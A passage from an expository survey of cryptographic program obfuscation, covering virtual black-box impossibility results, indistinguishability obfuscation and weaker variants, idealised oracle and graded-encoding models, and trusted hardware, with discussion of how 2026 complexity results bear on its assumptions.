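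The 2014 theorems depend on iO and witness encryption, and iO was only a conjecture when they appeared. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed iO from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied separately. A later version assumes that three problems are hard. The first concerns elliptic-curve groups with pairings, which are operations that combine two group elements. The second is solving linear equations when a small fraction of them are wrong. The third is distinguishing random bits from the output of a local pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits. The construction requires attacks on these problems to take at least about 2^(n^c) time, for some constant c > 0 that may be well below 1.

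In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which might seem to threaten these assumptions. ETH stated that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether an AND of three-variable clauses is satisfiable. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm without human input.

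According to Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) time and works for clauses of any fixed length. It gives no improvement for problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A comparable speed-up for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), which is far faster than OpenAI's algorithm.

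The refutation does apply directly to local generators. If each output bit depends on five seed bits, at most 32 clauses of five variables can express its value. Finding the seed is then a satisfiability problem with one variable per seed bit, which OpenAI's algorithm solves in 2^o(n) time, so we can no longer assume that breaking a local generator takes 2^(cn) time.

But iO needs only the weaker bound, 2^(n^c) with c below 1, and the new algorithm is much too slow to violate it. If c = 0.9 and n = 2^64, and we ignore the constant hidden in the O, the algorithm's exponent is n × 6/8, or 0.75n, while n^0.9 is about n/84. The gap widens as n grows. The algorithm also makes no difference in practice, because Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it just runs an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

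Cryptographers have so far commented mainly on lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 researchers, including Jain, Lin, and Yael Kalai, who co-authored both the 2005 and 2014 impossibility results. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of ETH and run on ordinary computers. It does not discuss iO or witness encryption.

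Its main subject is a different result, Anthropic's quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in time n^(O(log n)). This would break assumptions of the form 2^(n^c). For n = 2^20, again ignoring constants, n^(log n) is 2^400, while 2^(√n) is 2^1024. CIRG report no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices, and consider Anthropic's other findings evidence for the security of those lattices. Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction doesn't use structured lattices, but a large quantum computer would break its pairing groups anyway. The 2014 theorems are therefore better supported for classical attackers than for quantum ones.

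The puncturable PRF is the safest ingredient because it needs only a one-way function, which designers can build from hash functions. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) shares Cook's view that hash functions have little structure to exploit, though he runs a company that builds hash-based systems.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports that the US government has not said which deployed encryption is affected by the weaknesses that AI companies privately disclosed to it. If those weaknesses extend to pairing groups, the construction of iO would lose one of the three assumptions it relies on.

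Even without iO, VBB with auxiliary input would still be impossible in general, because Goldwasser and Kalai's theorem about filter functions does not depend on iO. If iO turned out to be impossible for programs like T, efficient VBB obfuscation would be impossible for them too. Two circuits of the same size that compute the same function give a simulator identical answers, so a VBB obfuscator must make their obfuscated versions indistinguishable, which is what iO requires.

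## Which weaker promises escape the impossibility?

Every VBB obfuscator also provides iO, but the converse is false, and cryptographers have defined several promises that lie between the two. Some keep the simulator but test it only on random circuits or allow it unlimited computing time. Others drop the simulator and require only that certain pairs of circuits look alike after obfuscation.

### Security for a random member of a family

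Barak and colleagues use a worst-case definition, in which the simulator has to match the attacker on every circuit. Average-case VBB requires a match only when the circuit is a random member of some family.

This makes a password checker much easier to simulate. An attacker might have a list of ten million common passwords and try each one on the obfuscated checker. A worst-case simulator has to try the same list on the oracle. But if the password is a random 128-bit string, the list contains it with probability below 2^−104, so the simulator needs no queries. It can obfuscate a checker for another random password and run the attacker on that.

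Cryptographic keys are random, so average-case security would be enough for many purposes. But Theorem 3.11 shows that, if one-way functions exist, no obfuscator can guarantee it for every family of functions. The proof uses a family in which any code for a randomly chosen function reveals a secret γ that queries to the function do not reveal.

*On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) lists several other families that cryptographers have obfuscated. Canetti, Micciancio and Reingold obfuscated point functions whose hidden point is random, under more general assumptions than the worst-case constructions need. Dodis and Smith obfuscated programs that accept any input close enough to a stored string, which is useful for noisy data such as fingerprints.

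Later constructions can obfuscate any program that computes some function of its input and compares the result with an unpredictable hidden value. Their security assumes that noisy linear equations are hard to solve. The tester D from the two-program proof is such a program, since it computes P(α) and compares it with β. An average-case obfuscator can therefore hide D on its own. The guarantee requires β to be unpredictable even to someone who knows α, so it fails once the attacker also has a copy of C, because C(α) = β.

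### A simulator with unlimited time

Bitansky and Canetti, in *On Strong Simulation and Composable Point Obfuscation* (2010), kept the worst-case requirement and strengthened the simulator instead. In virtual grey-box (VGB) obfuscation, for every PPT attacker A and polynomial p there are a simulator S and a polynomial q such that, for every sufficiently large circuit C in the family,

| Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C[q](1^|C|) = 1] | ≤ 1/p(n),

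where n is the input length and C[q] is an oracle that answers at most q(n) queries. S can compute for as long as it likes between queries.

For point functions this is still a strong promise. If α has 128 bits, the chance of finding it with a million queries is about 2^−108, and no amount of computation improves those odds. An attacker with the obfuscated program therefore learns almost nothing.

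VGB guarantees nothing for a PRF, because publishing the function with its key visible would satisfy it. Take a cipher such as AES with a 128-bit key and 128-bit outputs. The simulator queries two inputs and then tries all 2^128 keys. A wrong key matches both outputs with probability of about 2^−256, so almost certainly only the right key remains. The simulator can then write out the program and run the attacker on it.

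The 2001 counterexample does not rule out VGB, for the same reason. When Hom receives the truth table 0000, it returns an encryption of 0, which is a pair (r, f_K(r)). If K has 128 bits, 256 such replies almost certainly determine K. The simulator finds K by exhaustive search, decrypts α, and sends α to C′, which returns γ and the source code of D. Bitansky and Canetti use a variation of this family to prove that VGB is strictly weaker than VBB.

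They showed that no virtual grey-box (VGB) obfuscator works for all Turing machines, but they could not show the same for all circuits. The proof of Theorem 3.5 carries over to VGB because it relies on a limit on the number of queries the simulator makes, not on its running time.

### What short descriptions give away

The attack on the PRF's key is an extreme case of something that affects every class of programs with short descriptions. Suppose each program in the class has a description of s bits, so that there are at most 2^s of them. The simulator queries m random inputs and discards every program that disagrees with an answer. A program that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs survives with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so the chance that any such program survives is at most

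2^s (1 − ε)^m.

For s = 1 million and ε = 1%, 70 million queries reduce this bound to less than 2^−14,000. Any remaining program then agrees with the original on at least 99% of inputs. The number of queries grows only in proportion to s/ε, so an unbounded simulator can approximately learn every function of this kind, including any neural network with a polynomial number of finite-precision weights.

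VGB can still protect behaviour on rare inputs. For example, a password checker differs from the all-zero program on only one input, which is the secret. VGB also hides details of the code that do not affect the function, such as comments, because a simulator gets the same answers from any two circuits that compute the same function.

Bitansky and Canetti show that one obfuscator for point functions stays VGB-secure when an attacker holds any polynomial number of obfuscated checkers with related passwords. The proof assumes a strong version of the Diffie–Hellman assumption. An attacker might use one password to guess the next, so with t checkers there can be about n^t inputs worth trying. An efficient simulator cannot store that many if t grows with n, but an unbounded one can work out the relevant inputs as it goes. The result gives encryption that stays secure when the key is only weakly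 random or when the message depends on the key.

### Virtual grey-box as a stronger iO

Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, in *On Virtual Grey Box Obfuscation for General Circuits* (2014), found an equivalent definition of virtual grey box obfuscation, called strong iO, that involves no simulator. A distribution over circuits is concentrated around a function f if, on every fixed input, a random circuit from it disagrees with f with only negligible probability. Strong iO requires that the obfuscations of two distributions look alike whenever both are concentrated around the same f. For example, point functions with a random α are concentrated around the zero function, so under strong iO their obfuscations look like an obfuscation of the all-zero program. Ordinary iO doesn't directly guarantee this, because a point function and the all-zero program differ on one input.

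Proving that strong iO implies VGB means building a simulator, which works in two stages:

1. It keeps a list of candidate circuits and looks for a query that is certain to remove at least a fraction ε of them. After at most about s/ε queries no such query remains, so on every input all but a fraction ε of the candidates agree.
2. The attacker may contain information that lets it recognise the real circuit among these candidates. The simulator therefore queries a small set of inputs on which every recognisable circuit differs somewhere from the majority. If an answer departs from the majority, the list shrinks and the simulator starts again. Otherwise, it runs the attacker on an obfuscated random candidate.

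Strong iO guarantees that the small set in the second stage exists. If no such set existed, some of the recognisable circuits would be concentrated around the majority function. Their obfuscations would then look like those of the other candidates, so the attacker could not recognise them, which is a contradiction.

Strong iO gives full VBB for point functions and a few similar classes, because the simulator can store all the inputs it needs in advance and run efficiently. For circuits of logarithmic depth, Bitansky and colleagues obtain VGB from a strong assumption about graded encodings. These encodings let people add and multiply hidden numbers to a limited degree and test whether the result is zero.

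That assumption implies that no algorithm decides in time 2^o(n) · poly(|C|) whether a circuit C with n inputs ever outputs 1. OpenAI's fast algorithm for 3-SAT does not refute this, because the usual translation of a circuit into 3-SAT adds a variable for each gate.

### Differences that nobody can find

iO applies only to circuits that agree on every input. Differing-inputs obfuscation (diO), which Barak and colleagues also proposed, extends the guarantee to circuits that differ only where nobody can find the difference. Let f be a one-way function and y = f(α) for a random α. One program outputs 1 if f(x) = y and 0 otherwise, and the other always outputs 0. Anyone who finds an input on which they differ has inverted f, so diO requires their obfuscations to look alike.

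In the version that most applications use, a sampler produces two circuits and some auxiliary input. If no efficient algorithm given the circuits and the auxiliary input can find an input on which the circuits' outputs differ, the definition requires that nobody with the auxiliary input can tell the obfuscated circuits apart.

Boyle, Chung and Pass, in *On Extractability Obfuscation* (2014), used diO to obfuscate Turing machines without first turning them into circuits, a step that would make the program as long as its running time. They also used it to encrypt the names in a social network so that someone who knows a clique of, say, 100 people can read only the names in that clique.

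They also proved that every iO obfuscator already gives diO for circuits that differ on only polynomially many inputs. Suppose circuits C0 and C1 differ on a single n-bit input x*. Someone who can tell their obfuscations apart can find x* by binary search. For any threshold t, let M_t be a circuit that computes C1(x) for x < t and C0(x) otherwise. M_t computes the same function as C1 if x* < t, and the same function as C0 if not. They can therefore obfuscate M_t to learn whether x* < t, and find x* after n rounds.

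There is evidence that the general form of diO cannot be achieved for circuits that differ on many inputs. *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2014) considers two circuits, C0 and C1, that both contain the verification key of a signature scheme. C0 always returns 0, while C1 returns 1 if it is given a message with a valid signature and 0 otherwise. Finding an input on which they differ therefore means forging a signature.

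The auxiliary input is an obfuscated program that contains the signing key. It takes the code of any circuit P, computes a hash m of that code, signs m to get σ, and returns P(m, σ). Running it on an obfuscated copy of C0 or C1 shows which one it is. Someone who can only query the signing program learns at most one bit about each new signature, too little to reconstruct it.

This refutes general diO only if some obfuscator can hide those signatures in the signing program's code. Garg and colleagues conjecture that one can, so their conjecture and general diO cannot both be true. They find the conjecture more believable because anyone who broke a concrete version could prove it by showing a forged signature, and they know of no such attack. They still consider diO plausible for particular circuits with particular auxiliary input.

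*New Negative Results on Differing-Inputs Obfuscation* (Bellare, Stepanovs and Waters, 2016) assumes iO instead of the conjecture. It does this by using Turing machines, which accept inputs of any length, so the signing program can sign the whole code of P instead of a hash. The proof goes through the 2^k possible k-bit messages one at a time, so its assumptions must hold even against attackers with sub-exponential time. If one-way functions of that strength exist, diO of the same strength is impossible for Turing machines. The proof doesn't have to assume iO separately because diO implies iO.

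The attack does not work if a fixed polynomial limits the machines' input length, or if the auxiliary input must be short. It applies to circuits only indirectly, because diO for circuits yields diO for Turing machines when combined with fully homomorphic encryption and a strong kind of short proof.

### As good as any other obfuscator

Bitansky and Canetti show that iO is equivalent to a version of VBB in which the simulator has unlimited time and unlimited queries. Such a simulator can read off the entire function, so iO might seem to protect very little. But Barak and colleagues prove in Proposition 7.3 that an efficient iO obfuscator O hides whatever any other obfuscator O′ of comparable size hides. The argument assumes that the size of O′(C) depends only on the size of C:

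1. Add useless gates to C until it is as large as O′(C), and call the result C+. The circuits C+ and O′(C) have the same size and compute the same function.
2. By the definition of iO, nobody can tell O(C+) from O(O′(C)).
3. Anyone who has O′(C) can apply O to it and get O(O′(C)). Anything an attacker learns from O(C+) can therefore also be learned from O′(C).

O′ can be any method, including one that nobody has discovered or that takes unlimited time to run. The owner only has to add enough gates before obfuscating.

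Goldwasser and Rothblum turned this property into a definition. An obfuscator O is best-possible if for every efficient learner L there is an efficient simulator S such that L(O(C1)) is indistinguishable from S(C2) for any two circuits C1 and C2 that have the same size and compute the same function. Efficient iO satisfies this definition, because S can obfuscate C2 and run L on the result. Every best-possible obfuscator is also an iO. If L outputs the program it receives, then O(C1) and O(C2) are both indistinguishable from S(C2), and therefore from each other.

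The equivalence between iO and best-possible obfuscation depends on the obfuscator being efficient. An inefficient obfuscator can replace each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size and function, which gives perfect iO. The result may not be best-possible, because that first circuit can reveal facts that nobody could efficiently work out from another version. Goldwasser and Rothblum show that if even inefficient obfuscators could give best-possible security against attackers with unlimited computing power, the polynomial hierarchy (a series of complexity classes above NP) would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists consider this very unlikely.

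### When the best possible is not enough

A best-possible obfuscator may still reveal everything. Goldwasser and Rothblum give the example of ordered binary decision diagrams, programs that read each input bit once, in a fixed order, and branch on each one. Anyone can efficiently compute a diagram's unique smallest form, so replacing the diagram with that form is a perfect best-possible obfuscation within this class of programs. But for a point function with α = 1011, the smallest form has four nodes, and the branches leading to the accepting end are 1, 0, 1, 1, the bits of α. Every other diagram for the function also reveals α, since anyone can trace a path back from the accepting end.

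The same is true of the unobfuscatable circuit family in Theorem 3.11. Every circuit that computes C#D#C′ reveals the original source code, including the one iO produces. This does not contradict iO, which guarantees only that the obfuscated program reveals no more than other programs for the same function.

Whether iO hides a secret thus depends on what other programs compute the same function. A credit card number in a comment is safe, because a version without the comment behaves identically. It is less obvious that α is safe in a password checker that compares its input directly with α. An equivalent program stores y = f(α) and checks whether f(x) = y, where f is a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output. This program differs from the all-zero program only on the input α, which nobody can feasibly find, so by Boyle and colleagues' theorem the iO versions of the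 two programs are hard to tell apart. If the direct checker is padded to the same size before obfuscation, its iO version must hide α equally well.

iO therefore hides the random α in C alone, though it cannot do so when the same program contains D. *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025) derives the same kind of protection for point functions from a more general theorem, which also uses iO and injective one-way functions.

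Finding a suitable equivalent program can be hard. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (2025) reports that no known technique proves obfuscated pseudorandom permutations secure from standard iO. It therefore introduces a new kind of permutation, whose key can be changed to apply a second permutation to the outputs without anyone being able to detect the change from the obfuscated program. Designers who use iO often have to redesign the program in this way because they have no proof that obfuscating the existing one would keep its key safe.

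### Weaker promises and one-way functions

An efficient VBB obfuscator would provide a one-way function, by Lemma 3.9, but iO might not. If P = NP, one-way functions don't exist, but an efficient algorithm could still achieve iO by replacing each circuit with the alphabetically first equivalent circuit.

*Amplifying Randomized Encodings & Applications* (2025) studies an even weaker promise, weak iO, which lets attackers tell two obfuscations apart with probability up to 1 − 1/poly(N). It shows that weak iO still implies one-way functions unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. A second version allows sub-exponential running time but assumes that refuting 3-SAT formulas takes exponential time. That assumption no longer holds because the Exponential Time Hypothesis has been refuted, but the first version is unaffected.

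The connection between obfuscation and one-way functions is even weaker for quantum obfuscators. *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions* (Barhoush and Behera, 2026) describes an oracle relative to which VBB obfuscation of point functions exists but quantum-computable one-way functions do not. The proof of Lemma 3.9 uses the obfuscator's coin tosses as part of a function's input, but a quantum algorithm need not have coin tosses that anyone can fix in advance.

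### The promises compared

| Promise | Power of the simulator | Known impossibilities | Protection for a secret in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case VBB | Polynomial time and queries, on every circuit | All circuits, for efficient obfuscators | Hidden unless an efficient algorithm can find it from queries |
| Average-case VBB | Polynomial time and queries, on a random circuit | All circuits, if one-way functions exist | As above, but only for a random member of the family |
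| VGB | Unlimited time, polynomially many queries | All Turing machines; none known for all circuits | Hidden if polynomially many queries do not determine it |
| diO | No simulator | Turing machines with unbounded inputs, under sub-exponential assumptions; all circuits, if Garg and colleagues' conjecture holds | Hidden if nobody can find an input on which changing the secret changes the output, even with both versions of the code |
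| iO and best-possible | Unlimited time and queries (for iO) | None known against efficient attackers | Hidden if some equivalent program of similar size hides it |

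## Why does obfuscation become possible in idealised models?

Cryptographers can keep the full VBB promise if they change the setting. Since 2013, several have proved that VBB obfuscators exist for all circuits in idealised models, where everyone can call a perfect oracle. These proofs don't contradict the 2001 theorem, because its attack has to run the obfuscated program's complete code on encrypted data, and a program that calls an oracle has no complete code.

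### An oracle that makes obfuscation possible

Barak and colleagues gave the first example themselves (Proposition 4.14). Their oracle has two parts for every size k:

- O_k takes a circuit C with a k-bit description and k random bits, and returns a random-looking handle of 6k bits. No two inputs get the same handle.
- E_k takes a handle and an input y. If the handle belongs to a circuit C, it returns C(y), and otherwise it returns an error.

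To obfuscate C, the owner gets a handle for it and publishes a small circuit that passes the handle and its input to E_k. A simulator can give the attacker a random 6k-bit string in place of the handle, and answer any call to E_k on that string by querying C. The attacker might try to guess other handles, but only 2^(2k) of the 2^(6k) possible strings are handles, so a guess succeeds with probability 2^(−4k). Otherwise, the attacker must get other handles by calling O_k, and the simulator receives those calls.

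The 2001 attack on C#D#C′ fails here when the attacker tries to evaluate the obfuscated circuit with Hom. That circuit is now little more than a call to E_k, which Hom cannot make because it can only apply logical operations to two bits. The attacker cannot make the call directly either, because they have only encryptions of the input.

The designer of D also cannot add the call to Hom, because Hom takes 7k bits of input and a circuit with a k-bit description can send the oracle at most k bits in total. Therefore, no circuit can call the part of the oracle that runs that circuit's obfuscated version.

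The simpler attack, which uses two separate programs C and D, still works with any oracle (Proposition 4.13). D can be much larger than C, so it can be large enough to make the oracle calls that O(C) needs. With this oracle, it is safe to publish a single program, but it may not be safe to publish two programs that share a secret.

The 2001 theorem still applies if the oracle has a fixed size (Proposition 4.17). Suppose the oracle is a single function F with 256 input bits, and programs can be larger than that. Hom must then include one more operation, which decrypts 256 ciphertexts, calls F on the result, and returns an encryption of the answer. With 129-bit ciphertexts, a query to this operation is 33,024 bits long, however large the obfuscated program is.

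In this proof, the program being obfuscated calls the oracle itself. Ordinary programs don't, so later work only tries to obfuscate programs that cannot call the oracle. The obfuscator and the obfuscated program can still call it. D then cannot run an obfuscated program that depends on the oracle, even if the oracle is small.

Barak, Garg and colleagues (2014) point out in *Protecting Obfuscation against Algebraic Attacks* that it is trivial to find an oracle that allows obfuscation, because the oracle could encrypt programs and run them on request. A more useful oracle would do something simple that real cryptography might imitate.

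### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

In 2013, Garg, Gentry and four co-authors proposed the first candidate obfuscator for all circuits. They built it on graded encodings, which allow limited arithmetic on hidden numbers. In the idealised version, an oracle stores numbers modulo a large prime and gives users only handles, which are strings that reveal nothing about the numbers. Each number also has a label, which is a set such as {1, 2}. Users can ask the oracle for three things:

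- The sum or difference of two numbers with the same label.
- The product of two numbers whose labels have no element in common. The new label combines both sets.
- A test of whether a number is zero, if its label is the full set.

If the full set is {1, 2, 3}, a product can have at most three labelled factors, so the labels limit how many times anyone can multiply.

Brakerski and Rothblum (2014), in *Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation for All Circuits via Generic Graded Encoding*, and Barak, Garg and colleagues both obtain VBB in this model. They first turn a circuit into a branching program, which reads one or two input bits at each step and rearranges a few objects accordingly. For example, four steps with three cups in a row can compute x1 AND x2:

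1. If x1 = 1, swap the first two cups.
2. If x2 = 1, swap the last two cups.
3. Repeat step 1.
4. Repeat step 2.

If only one bit is 1, its two swaps cancel. If both are 1, the order changes from 1, 2, 3 to 2, 1, 3, then 2, 3, 1, then 3, 2, 1, and finally 3, 1, 2. The cups end in their original order unless x1 AND x2 is 1. By Barrington's theorem, five cups and at most 4^d steps are enough for any circuit of depth d. For depth 10 that is about a million steps, and for logarithmic depth the number of steps is polynomial.

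Each rearrangement is a matrix of zeros and ones, so running the program means multiplying matrices. The obfuscator picks random invertible matrices R0, R1, R2, … and replaces the matrix B_i for step i with R_(i−1) B_i R_i^(−1). Neighbouring random matrices cancel in the product, but the individual matrices for any one input look random. The obfuscator stores the entries of the randomised matrices in the oracle and publishes the handles. A user multiplies the matrices for their input and runs a zero test to check whether the final order differs from the original.

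The obfuscated program must include matrices for both values of every bit, so an attacker might treat x1 as 1 in step 1 and as 0 in step 3. Barak, Garg and colleagues prevent this with the labels. Suppose a program reads the same bit twice:

| | Label if the bit is 0 | Label if the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | {1, 2} | {1} |
| Second reading | {3} | {2, 3} |

Consistent choices give the full set {1, 2, 3}. Choosing 0 and then 1 fails because both labels contain 2, and choosing 1 and then 0 gives {1, 3}, which the oracle does not accept for testing. In the full construction, every step reads two bits, and every pair of bits is read together in some step. The labels therefore link the choices for different bits, so an attacker has to commit to a complete input.

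### How the simulator answers zero tests

The simulator doesn't have access to the matrices, but it can give the attacker handles for unknowns instead, because a handle contains no information about the number it stands for. When the attacker adds or multiplies, the simulator records the resulting formula. Only zero tests are difficult, because their answers depend on the real program.

For each test, the simulator splits the formula into pieces that each use the matrices for a single input x. For each piece, it queries C on x. The randomised matrices for one input reveal nothing except the program's output on it, so C(x) is enough to decide whether that piece is zero. The obfuscator also multiplies each matrix by its own random number, so nonzero pieces for different inputs are very unlikely to cancel. The simulator therefore reports zero only if every piece is zero.

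This simulator is efficient only if the formula has polynomially many pieces. Barak, Garg and colleagues use the interlocking labels to prove that it does. Brakerski and Rothblum had instead relied on the Bounded Speedup Hypothesis, under which no polynomial-time algorithm can search a super-polynomial set of assignments for a solution to any given 3-SAT formula. In their construction, an attacker who could test too many inputs at once would provide such an algorithm.

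OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 also refutes this stronger hypothesis. If all but m of the n variables are fixed at 0, OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm searches the remaining 2^m assignments in 2^(o(m)) time. When m grows slightly faster than log n, the algorithm searches a superpolynomial number of assignments in polynomial time. Brakerski and Rothblum's VBB theorem therefore relies on a false assumption, though this does not give an attack on their obfuscator. Neither their proof of iO in the same model nor Barak, Garg and colleagues' proof of VBB uses the hypothesis.

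Both constructions directly cover only circuits of logarithmic depth. For a deeper circuit, the obfuscator encrypts it with fully homomorphic encryption, and users evaluate it in encrypted form. The obfuscator then only has to obfuscate a shallow program that checks the evaluation and decrypts the result.

### Why a random oracle is not enough

Graded encodings are complicated, and it would be much more convenient to obfuscate programs with an ordinary hash function, which cryptographers idealise as a random oracle. Canetti and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general if trapdoor permutations exist, even for programs that make no oracle calls. They show how to turn any obfuscator that uses a random oracle into one that doesn't, at the cost of a few errors:

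1. Run the original obfuscator, and make up random answers to its oracle queries.
2. Run the resulting program on many random inputs. Answer its queries consistently with step 1, and make up answers to new ones.
3. Publish the program with a list of the queries and answers from step 2 only. When the program makes a query that isn't on the list, it uses a stored random answer.

Publishing the answers from step 1 as well would be simpler, but they could reveal the original program. The list from step 2 is safe to publish because anyone with the obfuscated program could have run it and compiled the same list.

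The new program can make an additional error only if it repeats a query from step 1 that never came up in step 2. This is unlikely, because a common query will almost certainly have come up in step 2 and a rare one is seldom repeated. If the obfuscator makes q queries and the program has size s, then sq/δ test runs keep the additional error below δ. For 1,000 queries, a program of size one million and an error of 1%, that is 10^11 runs, which is slow, but the number of runs still grows only polynomially. The result is an approximate VBB obfuscator that uses no oracle, which Bitansky and Paneth's robust unobfuscatable functions rule out.

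The proof also works for a random permutation that everyone can compute in both directions. *On the Impossibility of Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation in Idealized Models* (Mahmoody, Mohammed and Nematihaji) extends the proof to random trapdoor permutations, an idealised tool for public-key encryption.

### How much algebra is needed

Recording common queries isn't enough to remove an oracle that does arithmetic, because the answer to a new query may follow from earlier ones. If tests have shown that a − b and b − c are zero, then a − c must be zero, even if nobody has tested it.

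Mahmoody and colleagues describe how Pass and shelat dealt with this. The new obfuscator treats every successful zero test as a linear equation, and the published program reports zero whenever a new test follows from the equations it has. The program makes a mistake only if a number is zero but this doesn't follow from those equations. In a test run, the same event would add an independent equation, which can happen at most u times with u unknowns, so such events are rare after enough test runs.

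When products are allowed, the method treats each possible product of hidden numbers as a separate unknown. With 1,000 hidden numbers, there are about half a million products of two numbers but more than 10^100 products of 100 numbers, at which point the method is no longer efficient. Pass and shelat therefore rule out a VBB obfuscator for all circuits only when the degree, the number of factors in a product, stays constant. The 2014 constructions avoid this result because they multiply one matrix for each step of the program, so their degree grows with the number of steps.

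Pass and shelat's proof works only for finite fields, such as the integers modulo a prime. Mahmoody and colleagues extend it to every finite ring, and to idealised versions of all finite commutative groups, including those used in Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Counting independent equations doesn't work in such groups, so they count the combinations of equations that the program can already derive. Each surprise at least doubles this number. With 1,000 hidden elements in a cyclic group of size 2^256, at most 256,000 surprises are possible. These proofs also assume that trapdoor permutations exist.

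### A hash function with code

Canetti and colleagues' result applies to obfuscators that only query the hash function. A real hash function also has short code, which a designer can build into other programs. *The Pseudorandom Oracle Model and Ideal Obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model that allows this. A user picks a key k for a pseudorandom function F, and the oracle returns a random-looking handle h. Anyone with h can get F(k, x) from the oracle for any x, but only the user who picked k can run the function's code.

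Ideal obfuscation, which is stricter than VBB, is possible in this model. It requires a single simulator to produce a complete fake program that no efficient attacker can distinguish from the real one. This is impossible with ordinary code for functions that are hard to learn from queries. In the oracle model, the simulator controls the oracle, so it can leave answers out of the fake program and provide them later through the oracle.

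The construction uses functional encryption, in which a key for a function f lets its holder compute f(z) from an encryption of z but learn nothing else about z. Cryptographers had already used this to build iO, using a binary tree with one leaf for each input. The obfuscated program consists of a key and the ciphertext at the root, which contains C. Decrypting a node's ciphertext gives the ciphertexts of its two children, and decrypting a leaf gives C(x). For instance, to run C on 101, a user decrypts the root and then the nodes 1, 10 and 101.

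The security proof for this iO has to handle all 2^n inputs one by one, because nobody can tell which branches an attacker explores. Jain and colleagues therefore mask the result at each node v with F(k, v), and the attacker must query the oracle at v to remove the mask. These queries show the simulator which branch the attacker is on. When the attacker reaches a leaf x, the simulator queries C and chooses the oracle's answer so that removing the mask leaves C(x).

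An ordinary random oracle could not provide these masks, because functional encryption works on functions with explicit code. In the new model, the ciphertexts can contain k, and the key's function can run the code of F. The proof first replaces ciphertexts that contain k with ones that contain only the outputs an attacker could unlock. Once no copy of k is left, the proof can replace F's outputs with random values. The proof doesn't go through all the inputs, so Jain and colleagues need functional encryption to be secure only against polynomial-time attackers.

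To use the construction in practice, they suggest publishing k itself as the handle and letting F(k, x) be the SHA-3 hash of k followed by x. The attacker then also has the hash function's code. Security depends on the assumption that this code is useful only for computing hashes.

Jain and colleagues accept that the 2001 theorem rules out VBB for what they call contrived "self-eating" programs. The theorem doesn't apply within their model, because the programs they obfuscate make no oracle calls. They present their result as a reason to expect obfuscation to work for natural programs outside the model too. Cryptographers already trust many systems whose security proofs treat a hash function as ideal, even though that assumption also has contrived counterexamples. Jain and colleagues argue that treating obfuscation as ideal is no more reckless. Their examples of natural programs include machine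 learning models, whose parameters could leak sensitive training data.

Cryptographers have more recently used the model to look for obfuscation that would resist quantum computers. The IACR (2025), the main association of cryptologists, announced a paper that constructs a limited form of iO for general circuits in the model. This form is limited because the obfuscated program may be almost as long as a table of all its outputs. The construction assumes only that learning with errors, the problem of solving noisy linear equations, is hard. Cryptographers have also built full ideal obfuscation in the model from lattice assumptions, but some of those assumptions are new, and there are counterexamples to several versions of them.

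### What such a proof is worth

Brakerski and Rothblum regard their theorem as evidence of security because it rules out every attack that would work equally well with any graded encoding, so an attacker has to exploit something about the particular encoding. Barak, Garg and colleagues add that any weaker security property that VBB implies would follow from a concrete assumption about the encoding alone. They also see heuristic evidence that their obfuscator protects natural functions, but say that the proof doesn't help determine which functions those are.

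A real encoding can leak information that the ideal oracle does not. The oracle answers a zero test with yes or no, but the first candidate encodings return a number, and when the hidden value is zero, that number can reveal secrets of the encoding. *Post-Zeroizing Obfuscation* (2016) describes many of these "zeroizing" attacks, which use only the additions, multiplications and tests that the encoding permits. A better encoding might prevent them. Hash functions have a much better record, so SHA-3 is a more credible substitute for its oracle than these encodings were for theirs.

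No implementation of the oracle can prevent the 2001 attack. Once real code replaces the oracle, the obfuscated version of C#D#C′ is an ordinary circuit, and by Theorem 3.11 an attacker can recover its source. Brakerski and Rothblum acknowledge that this attack works against every possible graded encoding. They compare the situation with protocols that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. A different design might achieve the goal of those protocols without an oracle, but no design can achieve VBB obfuscation of all circuits. Bitansky and colleagues noted in 2014 that the proofs in ideal models had not yet helped anyone achieve VBB for ordinary code.

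Replacing the oracle can also endanger programs that are not contrived. The program T in Bitansky and colleagues' attack on PRFs cannot run a program that depends on an ideal oracle, but it can run the same program once SHA-3 replaces the oracle. A designer who relies on a proof in an idealised model therefore still has to assume that attackers have no harmful program that can run the obfuscated one.

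## Can trusted hardware or quantum states do what software cannot?

The 2001 attack needs the obfuscated program's complete code, so it fails if part of that code is inside a device the attacker cannot open. The oracles in the idealised models have no physical form, but a real chip can store a key and use it without revealing it. Obfuscation then depends on the attacker being unable to open the chip, so cryptographers have tried to find out how little the chip needs to store and do.

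### A processor that nobody can open

In the 1980s and 1990s, Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky studied the most direct solution, a processor that contains a secret decryption key. Owners publish their programs only in encrypted form. At each step, the processor fetches an encrypted instruction, decrypts it and carries it out. The user can read the memory outside the processor, but it contains only ciphertexts.

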